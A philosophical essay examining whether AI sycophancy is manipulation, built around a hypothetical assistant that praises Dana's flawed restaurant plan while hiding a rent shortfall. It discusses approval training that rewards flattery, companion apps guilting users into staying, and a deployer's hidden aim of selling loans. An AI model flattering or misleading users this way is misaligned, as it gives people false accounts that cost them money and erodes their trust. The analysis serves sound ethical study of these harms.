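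The companion apps resist what the user has just said she wants to do, while a flattering assistant like Dana's supports it. Someone could therefore spot the apps' pleading in a single reply, but would usually need to know something about the user's plan to recognise flattery.

### Verdicts on praise, pleading and accurate encouragement

The verdicts below again leave aside any requirement of intent. In the pleading case, the user stays longer than she had meant to.

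| Account | Praise for Dana's flawed plan | A companion app pleading with a user to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Trickery, judged by the influencer's beliefs (Mills, Noggle) | Unclear, because the model may have no settled view of the plan | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Trickery, judged by the facts (Hanna) | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is out of place |
| Barnhill | Yes, because false confidence is likely to be bad for her | Yes, if the guilt is out of place and staying is likely to be bad for her |
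| Tarsney | Yes, if it moved her away from a choice she would endorse when informed | Yes, if she would endorse leaving when informed |
| Pressure | No | Yes |
| Mistake account | Yes, because of her false belief | Yes, if she stays against her own judgment |

Accurate encouragement is not manipulation on any of these accounts. Suppose Dana had come back with a better plan, in which income from half-full tables covers the rent and her savings cover six slow months. If the assistant called this plan strong and told her she was well prepared, her belief would be true and her confidence would fit the facts. She would be focusing on the right things and would face no penalty for deciding against the plan. The praise would also lead her toward a choice she would endorse when informed.

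Encouragement can be accurate and still appeal to feelings. Noggle's example is someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. He calls this non-rational counselling and doesn't consider it manipulation. An assistant would be doing something similar if it reminded a nervous but well-prepared Dana how far she had come. Praising only the real strengths of her original plan would not count as non-rational counselling, because it would still hide the rent.

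Cohen thinks even truthful praise can be manipulative. He imagines a man who needs a favour from a woman who will do almost anything for people who flatter her. The man praises her at every opportunity, but only for things he sincerely admires. She needn't believe anything false, and he doesn't threaten her. If this is manipulation, it must be because of what he uses the praise for. An assistant's praise for Dana's better plan could be called manipulative for the same reason if the developer had rewarded praise to keep her subscribed.

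## Whether manipulation requires intent, and who the manipulator is

Many philosophers think that people manipulate others only if they mean to. If so, an assistant could flatter Dana into losing her savings without anyone having manipulated her. The argument has three premises:

1. Manipulating a person requires an intention to lead her astray.
2. The model has no such intention.
3. The developer and the deployer have no such intention either.

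Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, makes a similar argument about the algorithms that select posts and advertisements on social media. Standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and in many of these cases nobody can identify one. Graff concludes that philosophers should find another way to explain what is wrong with this influence.

The third premise is doubtful in the planned version of Dana's case, where the developer rewarded praise to keep users coming back. It looks true in the other versions, so there the argument depends on the first two premises.

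### Intending to influence and intending to mislead

A manipulator normally wants to influence someone, for example to get her to buy a car, but he need not want her to be mistaken about anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get someone to do what one wants is enough for manipulation if it comes with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, while negligence means failing to notice or prevent a risk one should have.

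Consider a salesman who says whatever seems likely to close the sale, whether or not it is true. He has no wish to mislead the customer and would be just as happy to sell to one who understood everything, but most people would still call him manipulative.

Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their intention. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives lavish presents to her relatives when she feels they neglect her. The gifts seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

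One could deny that Joan is manipulating anyone. Even if she is, she seems to have a motive that she doesn't recognise, so the example counts against requiring conscious intent but not against requiring a motive. A company could be in the same position if its staff sincerely said that they reward whatever users find helpful, but in practice kept only the changes that make people spend longer in the app.

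*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes a case closer to approval training. Some website tools automatically try out different designs on visitors and adopt whichever sells most. The chosen design may make a subscription very hard to cancel. The site's owner wanted more sales and didn't intend to trick anyone, but Klenk thinks the owner acts manipulatively by being indifferent to how the design works.

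These cases make the first premise look too strong, but intent matters as well as effect. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants a handkerchief belonging to Othello's wife among another man's things, and Othello concludes that she has been unfaithful. If a servant had put it there by mistake, Othello would have drawn the same false conclusion, but nobody would have manipulated him. Massimo Renzo's definition correctly excludes the servant's mistake, because it requires the manipulator to interfere intentionally with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons.

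The accident shows that manipulation takes more than a misleading effect, but not that the missing element is an intention to mislead. The salesman and the website's owner also differ from the servant because they adopted their methods for the effect on other people. Financial regulators disagree on a similar point. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

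### Whether a model can have intentions

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They do not claim that such systems have minds. The definition is meant to exclude things a system does by chance.

The paper also describes a stricter definition of intent by Henry Ashton, one of its authors, which borrows from criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

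Dana's assistant could have given a candid answer. If the result in question is her approval, the assistant may meet the other conditions too, since it can read her reply and training rewarded approval. If the result is her false belief about the rent, the case is much weaker, because training didn't reward false beliefs as such. Dana might have rated the answer just as highly if she had enjoyed the praise without believing it.

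It is hard to establish what a language model foresees, because researchers can't read its picture of the world directly. They can instead change the consequences of a system's behaviour and see whether it adapts. For example, they could tell the assistant that Dana gives high ratings only to answers that find faults. If it then mentioned the rent, this would be some evidence that it was aiming at approval. But a model can learn to treat users differently without planning anything, just as it learns to answer in French when someone writes in French. Similarly, the model that singled out gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations did so too systematically for it to be chance, but that doesn't prove that it was planning.

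The second premise is therefore probably true if it is about an intention to mislead, but may be false if it is about an intention to win approval. On Baron's view, intending to win approval could be enough for manipulation, provided that it makes sense to call a model reckless.

### The indifference account

Michael Klenk's account doesn't require an intention to mislead. In 2021 Klenk described manipulation as "careless influence". Someone acts manipulatively if both of these conditions hold:

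- He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method.
- He disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it had not revealed the other person's reasons to act, though he does not have to be aware of this. Someone who cares whether those reasons exist can still manipulate. For example, parents may know that their child has good reason to do something but use whatever method works best to get the child to do it, because the child is too young to follow the reasons. Klenk counts this as manipulative, though he suspects that it is often permissible.

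In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) explains that he dropped the word "careless" because it made people think of laziness, whereas manipulators often plan carefully. He now calls his account the indifference view, which defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means.

The new wording is also easier to apply to machines, because one can ask what explains an algorithm's output, while it is odd to say that an algorithm "disregards" something. Klenk therefore requires the influence to have a function, which it can have even if nobody intended that function. YouTube's "watch next" feature, for example, has the function of keeping people watching, and it selects videos that do this whether or not they give the viewer a reason to watch.

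Giving people sound reasons can be manipulative too. Klenk borrows Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects them to win her the election, and who would have used bad arguments if they had worked better.

### Applying the account to approval training

Approval training fits this account well. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the raters' reasons for liking them. If praise for flawed plans became common because it scored well, its effect on raters explains why Dana received it. Developers were already training assistants on human ratings when Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* treated chatbots tuned for effective influence as a future possibility. Winning a high rating is a way of influencing someone.

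The goal of this influence is for Dana to like the answer, and her decision to open a restaurant is a side effect. The account therefore implies that the praise was a manipulative way to get her approval, but it doesn't directly imply that anyone manipulated her into opening the restaurant. Klenk acknowledges that his 2021 account concerns acting manipulatively and doesn't explain what it is to be manipulated. His *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) takes up that question and argues that behaviour is manipulated when it is explained by an injustice, and the injustice need not involve anyone's intentions. On that view, Dana's decision might count as manipulated if she was entitled to hear about the rent.

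Developers reward accuracy as well as approval, which complicates the question further. Approval can also depend on reasons, as when a rater likes an answer because it points out a flaw she had missed. A useful test is whether the assistant would have given the same answer if it had not raised approval.

The earlier reward formula shows roughly how this works. In the example with both approval and accuracy rewards, the trained model flattered people whose plans were flawed 22% of the time. Without the approval reward, it would do so about 4% of the time. So roughly five in six of the flattering answers depend on the approval reward. The candid answers don't depend on it, since they would be more common without it (about 96% rather than 78%).

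The test can therefore show that approval probably explains Dana's answer, but it can't rule out that she got one of the few flattering answers the model would have given anyway. These come from the starting model, which may have picked up flattery from human writing. In that case, the flattery isn't manipulation on Klenk's account, because although revealing reasons doesn't explain it, no goal of influencing people explains it either. It's less clear whether the flattery is manipulation if the model copied it from another model that had learned it from ratings.

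Klenk suggests instead comparing the system's answer with the one it would have given if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A large difference is a sign of indifference. When asked about Dana's plan as if a stranger had written it, the system begins with the rent, which gives an idea of how an answer meant to reveal reasons would look.

This check can miss manipulation that the account covers. Suppose Dana returns with a sound plan, and the assistant praises it only because praise scores well. An honest adviser would have said the same, so the comparison finds no difference. But the assistant resembles Gorin's politician, and its accurate praise is still manipulative on Klenk's account. This is surprising, since the praise gives Dana a true belief and leads her toward a good decision. Calling the praise manipulative makes more sense as a criticism of how the assistant works than of what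 happened to Dana.

The account may also be too broad. Klenk accepts that it counts a great deal of ordinary selling as manipulation, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. It is harder to accept that dressing well for an interview is manipulation. Klenk uses this example against definitions that include too much, but his own account seems to include it too, since candidates usually choose their clothes to make a good impression, not to reveal reasons for hiring them.

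He also worries that all generative AI could turn out to be manipulative, which would make the label useless. In 2021 he suggested that there might be an obstacle in principle to non-manipulative machines, because most machines couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. Reading the account in terms of function helps with this worry. If a developer rewards answers for including whatever matters most to the user's question, the system gives those answers partly because they reveal reasons.

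### Machines as manipulators

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case that supports the idea that a machine can manipulate people when nobody behind it does. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest users, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm learns to show Americans far-right videos urging insurrection and gun advertisements. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others are repelled but can't look away. The engineer did not foresee this, so it seems wrong to say that the engineer manipulated the viewers.

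Pepp and colleagues also warn that dropping intent altogether would count too much as manipulation. They imagine Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

Their solution counts behaviour as manipulative only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour occurs. The algorithm recommends the videos partly because they hold people's attention in this way. The effect of the stranger's face on Daniel doesn't explain why the face looks as it does.

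Dana's assistant meets the second condition, since praise became common because of its effect on people. It is less clear that the assistant meets the first, because Dana thought about the answer and took it as evidence. The praise meets that condition more easily if the influence only has to subvert her reasoning. Unlike Klenk's account, this one wouldn't count accurate praise for her better plan as manipulation unless the praise still worked by bypassing her judgment.

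Sven Nyholm is more reluctant to call a machine a manipulator. In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (edited by Jongepier and Klenk, 2022), he follows Baron in treating manipulativeness as a vice, a tendency to steer other people in overly controlling ways. Only a moral agent who can be held responsible can have a vice, and he thinks no current technology is such an agent. But he rejects the view that technologies are mere tools. He prefers to say that they can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way and can belong to teams of humans and machines that manipulate people.

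Nyholm describes a military robot that operates by itself for a time. People still design it, monitor it, update it and decide whether to keep using it, so he regards what it does as teamwork. The same is true of an assistant. This view helpfully recognizes people's part in what the assistant does, even when no one chose the words on Dana's screen. But calling the developer, the deployer and the model a team doesn't show which of them did what.

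Nyholm's disagreement with Pepp and colleagues may be partly verbal. Both accept that a machine can do much of what a human manipulator does, and neither thinks this excuses the people behind it. Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm the manipulator but say the company must take proper precautions before releasing it.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions of manipulation by AI can draw on, and describe the problems with each, rather than offering a single definition.

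| Mark | Meaning | Dana's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour increases the system's reward in training | Present, if raters preferred praise for flawed plans |
| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how the behaviour affects an objective | Unclear |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences | Present to a large degree, because she doesn't know why it praised her |
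| Harm | She would have been better off without the behaviour | Present compared with a candid answer, but perhaps not compared with no answer |

A system has an incentive to influence someone when it can raise its reward by changing something about that person. Approval training creates this incentive by design, because the reward depends on someone's opinion of the answer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that models trained this way probably have an incentive to win approval by any means, unless something else constrains them. But a model may fail to act on an incentive, and it can also manipulate people without one by imitating manipulative writing.

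Defining manipulation without intent also causes problems. While a system is still learning, it may do something covert and harmful once, at random. Calling this manipulation seems too strict, even if the behaviour would have earned a reward, because the system doesn't do it consistently.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This rules out open manipulation. But Zaire, the marketing expert who began to doubt her decision not to have children, knew what the baby advertisements were doing and tried to resist them, and they didn't coerce her.

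Whether the praise harmed Dana depends on what we compare it with. If she would have opened the restaurant anyway, the praise left her no worse off than silence would have, but a warning might have saved her money. Choosing between these comparisons means deciding what an assistant owes its users, so the question of harm can't be purely factual.

Incentives are the most useful criterion for manipulation in practice, because a developer can change them without determining what the model intends. Carroll and colleagues also stress that designers remain responsible for safety even if a system has its own intentions.

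### The developer

A person can manipulate others through a tool without choosing the words it produces. Klenk mentions a fraudster who uses AI to write a message that seems to come from a child in distress. The fraudster is the manipulator even if he never reads the message.

The developer in the planned version has something in common with him, though it has never heard of Dana. Whether it meant to mislead users depends on why its staff rewarded praise. If they rewarded it even for bad plans because criticism drives people away, giving users false confidence was part of their method. If they only noticed that praise was popular and didn't care whether it was true, they didn't intend to mislead users but were at least indifferent to misleading them.

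The case is harder if the developer knew before release that the model flattered people. The developer could say that it used ratings only as evidence of what helps people and was not trying to influence anyone. That may have been true at first. But once its tests had shown the flattery, it knew that the ratings were partly rewarding something else, and it released the model anyway. This was reckless if the risk was unjustified. On Baron's view, it was also manipulation if the developer was trying to get users to do something, such as keep using the product. Most companies are trying to do that.

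A developer that doesn't know its model flatters people, because it never tested for flattery, seems negligent. But approval training is now well known to encourage flattery, so a developer that skips the tests may be knowingly taking that risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possibility: an algorithm is manipulative when and because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. By this definition, the unchecked version is manipulative. But two identical models giving identical answers could then differ in whether they manipulate people, just because one company was more careful than the other. The companies' care seems relevant to whom to blame, but not to whether the models manipulate people.

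### The deployer

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert influence that moves a user's beliefs, feelings or choices toward a goal she can't see. A hidden instruction from the deployer to "be encouraging" doesn't meet this definition on its own, because the goal must also be hidden. If the deployer had told the assistant to praise Dana's plan so that she would borrow, selling her a loan would be a hidden goal. The paper also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that agents with hidden incentives could measurably shift people's beliefs in everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term.

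On Klenk's account, the deployer's reason for the instruction is crucial, and the same two-word instruction could come from different motives. The deployer might have wanted users to stay calm enough to take in criticism, in which case it was trying to help them see their reasons. Or it might have found that discouraged users cancel their subscriptions, and not cared what encouragement would hide from them.

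If the deployer knew that the model tended to leave out bad news when told to be encouraging, the deployer was also reckless on Baron's view. A small firm that buys access to a model may not know this, while the developer could find out by testing.

### Where the views disagree

The table shows who manipulated Dana on each view, leaving the deployer aside.

| View | Planned | Known | Unchecked | Checked |
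|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to lead astray | Developer, if false confidence was part of its plan | No one | No one | No one |
| Aim to influence, with recklessness (Baron) | Developer | Developer, if it was trying to influence users | No one, unless it knew the risk | No one |
| Designer's lack of care | Model, because of the developer's conduct | Model, for the same reason | Model, for the same reason | No one, if the developer was careful enough |
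| Indifference (Klenk) | Developer and model | Model, and the developer if it was indifferent | Model, and the developer if it was indifferent | Model, if approval explains the answer |
| Function without intent (Pepp and colleagues) | Model, if the praise bypassed or subverted Dana's reasoning | Same as planned | Same as planned | Same as planned, if approval explains the answer |
| Manipulation-like influence and teams (Nyholm) | Developer and model as a team | Manipulation-like influence, and perhaps the team | Manipulation-like influence | Manipulation-like influence |

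The planned version can count as manipulation, or something close to it, on all these views. Those who think manipulation requires an intention to mislead disagree about the known version with those who think recklessness is enough. The salesman example is a good reason to side with the second group, since people who don't care whether they mislead others can manipulate them just as effectively as people who want to.

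In the checked version the developer has behaved well, so any manipulation has to come from how the model works. In the worked example, the accuracy reward made flattery much rarer, but most of what remained still depended on approval. A careful developer can therefore release a model that sometimes manipulates people in the functional sense, without the developer being a manipulator. If the developer had removed the approval reward, the remaining flattery would have come from the starting model and would be much harder to call manipulation.

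Dana sees the same conversation in every version, so it can't show which version is true. Klenk points out more generally that words are rarely manipulative in themselves. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. To find out whether the developer or the deployer manipulated Dana, someone would need to know why the developer chose its rewards, what it found in tests before release, and what the deployer wanted from an encouraging assistant.

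## Whether users' preference for flattery makes it acceptable

Even if someone did manipulate Dana, doing so may not have been wrong. A developer could argue that flattery is acceptable because users enjoy it and come back for more.

### The case for giving people what they want

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants preferred and trusted the flattering answers. Eisikovits and Turner, in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* (2026), describe how users protested at losing a flattering assistant when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Many subscribers had grown attached to the old model's warm, agreeable tone, and they complained so much that OpenAI restored access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had to acknowledge that the company had botched the release.

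Shaoshuai Meng warns in a letter to *Science* that reducing sycophancy might make assistants seem less empathetic and less usable (quoted in the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026).

The best version of this defence appeals to respect for users as well as their enjoyment. Adults are entitled to make choices that are bad for them, and they usually know more about their own lives than a software company does. A user might know that she is easily discouraged and would never start anything if her assistant were critical. A developer that makes the assistant criticise her plans anyway is deciding for her what is good for her.

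Respect for people's choices can also count against flattery. Cass Sunstein argues in *Manipulation As Theft* that manipulation replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less about their situation. If flattery does this to users, a company can't defend it by saying users know best.

The complaints about losing GPT-4o are also weaker evidence that users want flattery than they seem. Subscribers lost a familiar manner, warmth and flattery all at once. An assistant can be warm without flattering anyone, so the complaints don't show that subscribers wanted to be told that a bad plan was good.

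### What Dana wanted

Dana would probably have given the answer a thumbs-up when she read it, but she would have been rating what she took to be an honest assessment. Someone who is delighted with a forged painting because she thinks it is genuine doesn't want a forgery. Many high ratings for flattery may rest on the same mistake, since Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the flattering models as fair or honest.

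A better guide is what Dana would want after learning the facts and thinking about them. In *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), the philosopher Patricia Greenspan considers the idea that manipulation is justified only if the person would endorse the method as well as the result. In one of her examples, a friend cheers a man up by drawing his attention to the good things in his life. Telling him the plan beforehand might spoil it, but he can approve of it afterwards.

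Greenspan also discusses the philosopher Annette Baier's test, which says that trust is appropriate if it would survive the person finding out which of their own traits the other party is relying on. Trust in the friend would normally survive this. Dana's trust in the assistant probably wouldn't, because she would learn that it depended on her wish for good news and that almost any plan would have earned the same praise. She might still be glad she opened the restaurant, but she would be approving of the result and could still object to the method.

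Passing Baier's test may not be enough to make flattery acceptable. Greenspan imagines a professor known for her high standards, whose colleagues put her in charge of a tenure decision about a woman they don't want to be seen criticising. The professor knows what they are doing, values her own standards and agrees with their view of the candidate, but she can still resent being their puppet. Similarly, a user might happily admit that she likes praise and still resent a company that uses this to keep her subscribed.

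Informed consent requires a person to understand what she is agreeing to and to agree beforehand, so approval afterwards is not enough. Dana did not consent in this way, and she never saw the deployer's instruction to "be encouraging". A company also can't rely on consent that the flattery itself produced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. If an assistant has praised a user every day for a month, the praise is part of why she says she likes it that way.

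### "Just cheer me on"

Suppose Dana had instead pasted in her plan and written "Just cheer me on." This is about as clear as consent to flattery gets. An assistant that praises every plan on request will praise a flawed plan as readily as a sound one, so its praise gives her no reason to become more confident in hers. If she understands what she asked for, the praise might still sway her, but she is much less likely to mistake it for an assessment.

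Her request clearly covers an enthusiastic tone, attention to the plan's strengths and silence about small faults. It less clearly covers silence about the rent. She may have assumed, when she asked for encouragement, that nothing was seriously wrong, in which case she would still want to know about the rent.

Timing matters too, because a warning about the rent would be more useful to Dana the night before she signs the lease than after she has signed and can't get out of it. Before she signs, the assistant could say that it sees a serious problem and ask whether she wants to hear about it. If she then said no, her consent would cover much more.

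Consent is also limited by its purpose. In Greenspan's example, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens' song, and his crew mutinies while he is tied up. He had agreed to be tied up, but not for that purpose. Similarly, Dana's request for encouragement doesn't allow the deployer to use her good mood to sell her a loan. Nor does it cover her question the following week about whether she can afford the lease, and she can't consent on behalf of her brother. The same limits apply if she chooses an encouraging tone in the app's settings.

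Some people think users already have enough control. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports tells users, "You get what you ask for", and recommends asking for the truth, but also warns that a model may start with sharp criticism and gradually go back to praise. In any case, Dana did ask for the truth when she asked whether her plan was sound.

### White lies and other harmless manipulation

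In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), Cohen denies that manipulation always counts against an act, even slightly. He considers features that could make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, and argues that none of them is present in every case. He also thinks manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when reasoning wouldn't work.

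His book gives everyday examples. A parent tells a small girl who won't change out of her pyjamas that getting dressed first would prove she is a grown-up. Someone who is late for a meeting exaggerates the reason so that a sensitive colleague won't feel disrespected. Cohen (2025) adds in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* that manipulation is often essential to politeness, so it can be a way of respecting people.

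Cohen is probably right that a lot of everyday manipulation is harmless. But even if no single fault is present in every case of manipulation, a particular case can have several. Dana's case includes a misleading answer to a direct question about a plan that would use up her savings. Being common doesn't excuse manipulation either, since Cohen also lists websites designed to keep people on a page as long as possible.

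The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a similar argument about autonomy by Sarah Buss. She holds that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that someone who values their autonomy could reasonably accept being manipulated to some extent. Her main example is romantic love, which may even require some manipulation.

One reply is that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their own goals, which is a loss of autonomy in at least one sense. Dana chose freely to open a restaurant, but she wanted one that would survive. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, also disagree with Buss about how much autonomy can explain. Even if Buss is right about love, business advice is different. People who are courting expect some charm and can allow for it, and they usually get to know each other better before risking much.

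### From a friend to a product

A friend who praises a bad dinner knows that little depends on the praise, and would probably be more honest if the cook were about to spend her savings on a restaurant. Dana's assistant praised her even though it had her whole business plan.

The number of users also matters. Suppose one flattering answer in 10,000 leads to a serious loss. A friend who tells a few white lies a year will probably never cause one, but an assistant that gives a million flattering answers a day will cause about 100 a day. The benefits grow with the number of users too, so scale alone can't turn a good practice into a bad one, but it does make the losses predictable. The friend can reasonably ignore a tiny risk, while the developer has to decide whether comforting most users justifies serious losses for a few who never agreed to the trade.

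Friends also differ from each other, so if Dana had asked five of them, one might well have mentioned the rent. But five answers from the same assistant could all have the same bias.

In a February 2026 paper on the ethics of AI sycophancy, Eisikovits and Turner describe harms beyond individual bad decisions. They think constant praise makes people worse at recognising their own weaknesses and prepares them badly for human relationships, which involve friction and boredom. Following Aristotle, they say the best kind of friendship needs trust and equality, which a flatterer can't offer. They also worry about politics, because democracies depend on people being able to report unwelcome facts. Their example is the Allied officers in the Second World War who told their superiors what was going wrong with the bombing campaign.

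There is little evidence yet for these long-term effects. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found only small ones.

Eisikovits and Turner also point out that people who suspect flattery begin to doubt the praise they receive. This weakens the argument that flattery gives users what they want. If Dana later returned with a sound plan, she would deserve the praise but have little reason to believe it, because the assistant praises most flawed plans too. Many users presumably want praise they can believe, which an assistant that flatters them can't provide.

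### Harm, autonomy and using people

The simplest reason to call the flattery wrong is that it contributed to heavy losses. Dana's enjoyment of the answer doesn't excuse this, because she didn't know the risk she was taking, and her brother lost money without enjoying the answer at all. But harm can't be the only objection to manipulation, since people also object to being manipulated for their own good.

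Loss of autonomy would explain that objection, but manipulation can sometimes increase a person's autonomy overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers. Flattery could help a timid but capable person start a business that makes her independent.

Other philosophers object that manipulators operate people like devices. In Massimo Renzo's version, the manipulator uses a person's own ability to reason for the manipulator's ends. Renzo's objection fits the planned version of Dana's case, where the developer used her wish for good news to keep her subscribed. It fits the checked version poorly, since the developer was trying to remove the flattery.

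The developer in the planned version measured which answers people rated highly, but didn't ask Dana what she wanted from an adviser. It couldn't tell from the ratings whether those people would have wanted the answers if they had known what was missing. This weakens the defence it might offer, that its only aim was to satisfy Dana's wishes.

### The terms between Dana and the app

Greenspan thinks manipulation is wrong, when it is wrong, because it sets unfair terms for dealings between people. She compares it to price-fixing. The manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over another person's choice, so whether an influence is objectionable depends on the relationship. People allow a friend to cheer them up and a teacher to motivate them, so they can't complain when this happens. Someone with little power may also have an excuse for manipulating someone with more, like an employee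 who can only get a good idea accepted by letting the boss think it was his own.

Neither excuse helps much here. The companies had far more control over the terms than Dana did. She also asked a small-business app to assess a plan, rather than treating it as a friend who cheers her up. People who ask for an assessment normally expect to be told of any serious problem, as they would by an accountant. An app advertised as a source of daily encouragement would have a better defence, though perhaps not if a user asked it about a lease.

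Greenspan notes that manipulation often depends on leaving the terms of a relationship unstated, and gives flattery as an example. She recommends stating them, even if this takes the magic out of some relationships. In Dana's case, the terms would be roughly "You pay us every month, and we call your plan strong whether or not it is." Some people might accept this from a companion app, but hardly anyone would from a business adviser. The deployer's hidden instruction made the terms worse without giving Dana a chance to object.

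If everyone came to discount an assistant's praise as they do an estate agent's description of a house, Dana would have less reason to feel betrayed. But the app would then be of little use for what she bought it to do.

### Which rights are at stake?

Gibert (2023) argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some right against interference, not because of what it does to a person's reasoning.

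In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) describes three of the cases she relies on. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, provoking him into bad risks. A negotiator exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. All three tactics make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them wrongs that person.

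Parmer replies that people disagree about whether many such tactics are acceptable. Even if the tactics are acceptable, manipulation could still be wrong by default, with exceptions for games and other competitions whose conventions allow it. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for manipulating him or for locking him up, yet locking people up is normally wrong.

Both views can lead to the same conclusion about Dana, because she wasn't competing with her adviser. The right most clearly at stake is a right not to be misled, which Gibert uses to explain a similar case. In that case, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. If Tom has a right not to be misled by a true statement, Dana presumably has a right not to be misled by praise that leaves out the rent.

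Dana may also have a right to the honest advice she paid for, but this is a right to a service, so it doesn't fit easily among Gibert's rights against interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions recent work on a right to mental integrity, which might protect people from having their weaknesses exploited. Sunstein goes further than Gibert and defends a moral right not to be manipulated at all.

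If Gibert is right, nobody has to settle the definition of manipulation before deciding whether the companies wronged Dana. Parmer doubts that this makes the problem easier, since people also disagree about rights and Gibert offers no general theory of them. Some of the earlier disputes also return in a new form, such as whether a developer can infringe a right not to be misled without knowing that its model flatters people.

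Klenk's account surprisingly implies that even accurate praise for Dana's improved plan could be manipulative. Gibert's view does help here, because it lets us accept this and still deny that the praise was wrong, provided that it infringed none of Dana's rights.

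## Whether manipulated users are less responsible for what they do

Dana assured her brother that the plan was sound, and he lost the money he lent her. She might say that the flattery was to blame and not her. Her defence would run like this:

1. Someone manipulated Dana into giving her brother the assurance.
2. Manipulating a person into an act lowers her responsibility for it.
3. The responsibility she loses passes to the manipulator.

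Whether someone manipulated the user depends on how one defines manipulation and on what the developer did. But even if someone did, it doesn't follow that she is less responsible, or that some of her responsibility passed to anyone else.

### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

The idea that responsibility passes to the manipulator assumes there is a fixed amount of it to divide, so the more the developer bears, the less Dana does. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, say that people can think manipulation reduces responsibility without accepting this idea, and they cite arguments against it by the philosophers Kaiserman and Sartorio.

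Suppose two arsonists, unaware of each other, set fire to opposite ends of a barn, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Neither can claim to be only half responsible because of the other's fire. If it took both fires to destroy the barn, each arsonist contributed less and so may be less responsible for the loss. But the same would be true of an arsonist whose fire combined with a lightning strike, even though lightning can't be responsible for anything. If he is less responsible, it is because he contributed less, whether or not anyone else is guilty.

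The developer is much more responsible in the planned version of Dana's case, where it rewarded praise to keep users subscribed, than in the checked version, where it tried to remove the flattery. But in both versions Dana reads the same answer, takes the same care and says the same thing to her brother. There is no obvious reason she should be less responsible just because the developer behaved worse.

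The idea that responsibility transfers from victim to manipulator also fails if the manipulator can't be responsible for anything. Philosophers sometimes test it by imagining a manipulator who is insane. If the victim still seems less responsible, the responsibility they lost can't have gone to the manipulator. On some accounts, the model manipulated Dana and no person did. If models can't be responsible, no one would bear any responsibility that passed from Dana to the model.

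Unlike responsibility, compensation has a fixed total. If the brother lost $30,000, every dollar the developer pays him reduces what Dana has to pay by a dollar. People often discuss responsibility when deciding who should pay, which may be why they so easily think of it as a fixed sum too.

### The three bomb cases

Massimo Renzo uses three versions of a story to ask why manipulation should make any difference. In each, Bianca has strong evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb that will kill many innocent people. She can kill him at no significant cost to herself, and reasonably thinks it is her duty. In fact Clint is innocent. The versions differ only in what misled her:

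- Al, who dislikes Clint and knows he is innocent, deliberately gives Bianca misleading evidence.
- Odd lighting in the building creates an optical illusion.
- Al reasonably but wrongly believes that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and persuades Bianca in good faith.

Bianca reasons equally well in all three versions, does the same thing on the same evidence, and can't tell whether Al is lying or sincere. Yet if manipulation lowers responsibility, she should be less responsible when Al lies to her than in the other two versions.

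Sarah Buss gives the most forceful argument that the source makes no difference. She argues that manipulating someone into an act does not stop it from being that person's own. Bianca would have done the same if the evidence had arisen naturally, and then nobody would doubt that the act was hers.

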